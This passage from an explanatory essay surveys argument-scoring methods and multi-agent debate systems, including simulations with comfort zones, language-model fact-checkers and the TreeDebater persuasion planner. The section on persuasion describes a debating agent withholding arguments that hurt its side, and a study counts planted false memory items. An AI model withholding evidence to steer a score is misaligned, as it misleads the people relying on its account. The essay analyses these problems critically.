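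Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues simulated larger groups whose members want the public score to match their own opinion. They used the *h-categorizer* instead of DF-QuAD. It handles only attacks, and divides an argument's weight by 1 plus the total strength of its attackers:

H(a) = w(a) / (1 + Σ H(b)), summing over every b that attacks a

With all weights at 1, this is Besnard and Hunter's scale from the museum example.

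Each agent knows some of the arguments in a debate, and its opinion is the score of the main issue in its private graph. The agents agree on which arguments attack which. The public graph begins with only the issue. In each round, all agents move at once, and each may add one argument that attacks something already in the public graph. The debate ends when no agent adds an argument.

An agent is comfortable when the public score is in its *comfort zone*, meaning within a set distance of its own opinion. An uncomfortable agent picks at random from the arguments that would bring the public score closer to its opinion. This move is called a *better response* because it needn't be the best one available. A comfortable agent may also add an argument if the score would stay in its comfort zone.

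This can make an agent attack a claim that it favours. In one example, an agent whose score for the issue is 0.75 begins by attacking it, because an unattacked issue scores 1. A second agent, at 0.5, attacks it in the same round, and the two attacks together lower the score to 0.33. The first agent then adds rebuttals until it has none left, and the debate ends with the score at 0.43.

After each round, agents may learn the arguments that others have added. Agents have a confirmation bias, so they are more likely to learn an argument that moved the public score towards their opinion than one that moved it away. In a second version, agents also vote for each new argument they now hold and against each one they don't. The sigmoid formula converts these votes into the arguments' weights.

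The experiments used seven agents and random trees of 20 arguments, with 1,000 debates for each question. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no linear relation. *Dissatisfaction* is the distance between the final public score and an agent's own score. The *merged score* is the score the issue would get if all the agents' arguments were pooled and weighted by how many agents held them.

| Relation | Without votes | With votes |
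|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning, and distance of the outcome from the merged score | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Width of the comfort zone, and number of comfortable agents | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Chance of learning, and average dissatisfaction | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| Number of identical agents, and their dissatisfaction | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Arguments known at the start, and dissatisfaction | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Chance of learning, and spread of final opinions | −0.67 | −0.62 |

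The second row is nearly true by definition, since more agents count as comfortable when the comfort zone is wider. The results on learning are more informative, because learning can also drive agents apart. In one of the paper's examples, two agents with different graphs both score the issue 0.5. After one learns an argument from the other, its score rises to 2/3. But on average, agents that learned more ended closer together and closer to the outcome.

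Knowing many arguments helped an agent more than having allies. In the version without votes, a group of identical, poorly informed agents counts for no more than one such agent. Voting removed almost all of the relation in the first row, so a feature that many websites would add without much thought changed how well the debate reflected what its participants knew. (The fifth row is identical in the two versions down to the last published digit, so one entry may be a copying error.)

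The agents in these simulations choose at random among acceptable moves, so the results don't show which claim an agent should engage. The results also may not carry over to DF-QuAD. An attacker of strength 1 halves its target's strength under the h-categorizer but reduces it to 0 under DF-QuAD, so single moves would probably overshoot comfort zones more often.

### Language-model systems that select their disputes

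Some recent systems argue only about selected points, mostly to save computation. *Contestable Multi-Agent Debate with Arena-based Argumentative Computation for Multimedia Verification* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) checks images and videos by splitting each case into six claims, covering what the material shows, where, when, who is involved, why somebody posted it and whether it is authentic. Each claim has a small graph of evidence with a neutral root, scored with the quadratic energy semantics. The base score of each piece of evidence combines the reliability of its source, corroboration by other sources, consistency between text and image, and relevance.

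If a supporting and an attacking argument have nearly equal base scores, a judge model compares them. The system then adds β(2w − 1) to each argument's base score, where w is the share of its comparisons the argument won and β is small. Winning every comparison therefore adds β, and losing every one subtracts it. The system usually skips this step for easier claims, such as claims about a location with a clear landmark. If a claim's final score is between 0.45 and 0.55, the system passes it to a stronger model or a person.

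Near-equal base scores are only a rough guide to which clashes matter. Deciding between two arguments tied at 0.2 would hardly change the claim's score. The score band used to escalate claims to a person is also a rough guide. A claim with one supporter of strength 0.3 and no attackers scores 0.54 and goes to a person, who will need to search for evidence, while a claim with ten supporters and nine attackers, all of strength 0.5, scores 0.60 and is not escalated. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with one case, in which the score for the claim that a video showed an Indian Rafale jet in a particular military operation fell to 0.18. They give no accuracy figures, so the value of selecting clashes this way remains untested.

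*ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fact-checker whose selection rule is closer to inquiry. It splits a claim into sub-claims and investigates the one with the highest priority next. Priority is a weighted combination of the sub-claim's importance and its parent claim's uncertainty. Once the system has reliable evidence that a branch is true or false, it drops the remaining questions in that branch, so it wouldn't keep investigating the back lane. ToE was the most accurate method in six of eight comparisons, each on a sample of 50 claims. But it wasn't compared with a version that checks sub-claims in random order, so the priority rule may have contributed little. In a separate test on 30 claims, removing the search for counter-evidence lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 63.3%, a difference of five claims. The sample is small, but the result fits the advice to look for objections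 to untested arguments.

Other systems use disagreement to decide what to debate. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), several agents work through a question in steps and debate only the earliest step at which they conflict. The agents in *A Discordance-Aware Multimodal Framework with Multi-Agent Clinical Reasoning* (2026) assess knee osteoarthritis, and they debate a case when a score for the mismatch between joint damage and pain passes a threshold, or when two of them interpret the case differently. Qnt-Arg leaves the choice to the language model. Han and colleagues describe how, for its second layer, each agent decides which first-layer argument to support and which to attack, and may pick its own. Adding that layer hardly changed accuracy, so unguided choice doesn't seem to help much.

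No published test seems to compare the performance of language-model agents that engage the most contested claim with that of agents that follow another rule. The closest is *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), in which agents debate using a shared memory that contains contradictory facts. The memory can return either a single winning fact or a ranked set of the conflicts. Returning the conflicts raised the F1 score by 0.34 and reduced the number of cases in which planted false items succeeded from 22 to 7 of 122.

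This is good evidence for showing agents the disputes, but it provides little evidence about the ranking, because the ranking and the extra information changed together. In an earlier run, the gain was only 0.084 because a retrieval limit excluded three quarters of the planted contradictions, and a selection rule can only choose among disputes the system has found. A direct test of the ranking would keep the model, debates and number of moves fixed, vary only the selection rule, and check the verdicts against known answers.

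### Persuasion or inquiry

Choosing by effect on the score is a natural rule for an agent that has been told to win. TreeDebater, which Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built for timed competitive debates, uses a version that looks several moves ahead. It values an argument x by

f_k(x) = f₀(x) − γ · max f_{k−1}(y), taking the maximum over the possible replies y

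where f₀ is the argument's immediate force, k is the number of further replies considered and γ discounts them. With γ = 1, a point worth 0.8 with a reply worth 0.7 is less attractive than a point worth 0.6 whose best reply is worth 0.1.

Listeners voted before and after full debates. TreeDebater won over the most listeners more often than an earlier system did, by 46% to 13% with one language model and 40% to 30% with another. These figures come from only four and seven motions, with three listeners per debate. The winner was whoever swayed the audience, so the results show that planning can help an agent persuade, but not whether listeners ended up with better beliefs.

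Such an agent is a danger to a truth-seeking debate because it withholds arguments that hurt its side. Suppose it supports the closure and holds two arguments of strength 0.5. One is a new reason to doubt A1. The other, that the survey behind R1 took place on a sunny Sunday, attacks R1. If the agent shares only the first, C scores 0.80 instead of the 0.75 it would score with both, so the town sees a score 0.05 higher than the agent's information justifies. Agents with comfort zones have a milder form of this fault. They don't push a score beyond what they believe, but once it is inside their zone, they withhold any argument that would move it out.

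The usual fix is to add an opponent that searches just as hard for the sunny Sunday. This works only if the opponent knows or can find out about the survey, and a system with one well-informed agent and one weak one may be little better than a single advocate. The human studies described earlier support having two sides, but they didn't test debates in which both sides choose moves by their effect on a score.

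Another remedy is for an agent to report whichever argument would change C most, up or down. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) partly takes this approach. It assigns each debater an answer to defend but also includes instructions to expose decisive errors on either side, accept valid points and prioritize tests that would flip the result. A debater that followed these instructions would mention the sunny Sunday. But a model may not follow them when they conflict with its assigned side, and a reader of the transcript can't see what it left out.

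Making agents care more about truth may also be less reliable than it sounds. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, model two debaters who each hold a true-or-false view on several statements. An argument rules out some combinations of views, and a debater whose combination is ruled out has to change as few views as possible. Each debater's payoff is

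u = w · v − d

where v is the number of true beliefs at the end, d is the number of changes of mind along the way and w is how much the debater cares about truth.

When arguments are always valid, pairs with at least one *bold* debater tend to reach the most accurate beliefs. A bold debater argues from premises that someone accepts, possibly the debater itself, to a conclusion that the same person rejects. An agent that wants the truth should therefore look for contradictions in its own position as well as in its opponent's, which an agent following a rule for winning would not do.

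If w, the weight debaters place on truth, is low, both do best by refusing to debate. Raising w usually helps, but over a narrow range it lowers the pair's accuracy. In that range, the equilibrium requires debaters to randomize their strategies, and the more each cares about truth, the more often the other must use unhelpful strategies. This result assumes that debaters dislike changing their minds. A language model has no obvious reason to dislike it unless its training or assigned side gives it one.

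Handfield and colleagues also allowed invalid arguments at a certain rate. Bold debaters then did worse than more restrained ones in long debates, because they kept arguing until only one combination of views was left, and each further argument risked ruling out the truth. Language models make such errors too, so an agent that engages contested claims also needs a rule for when to stop.
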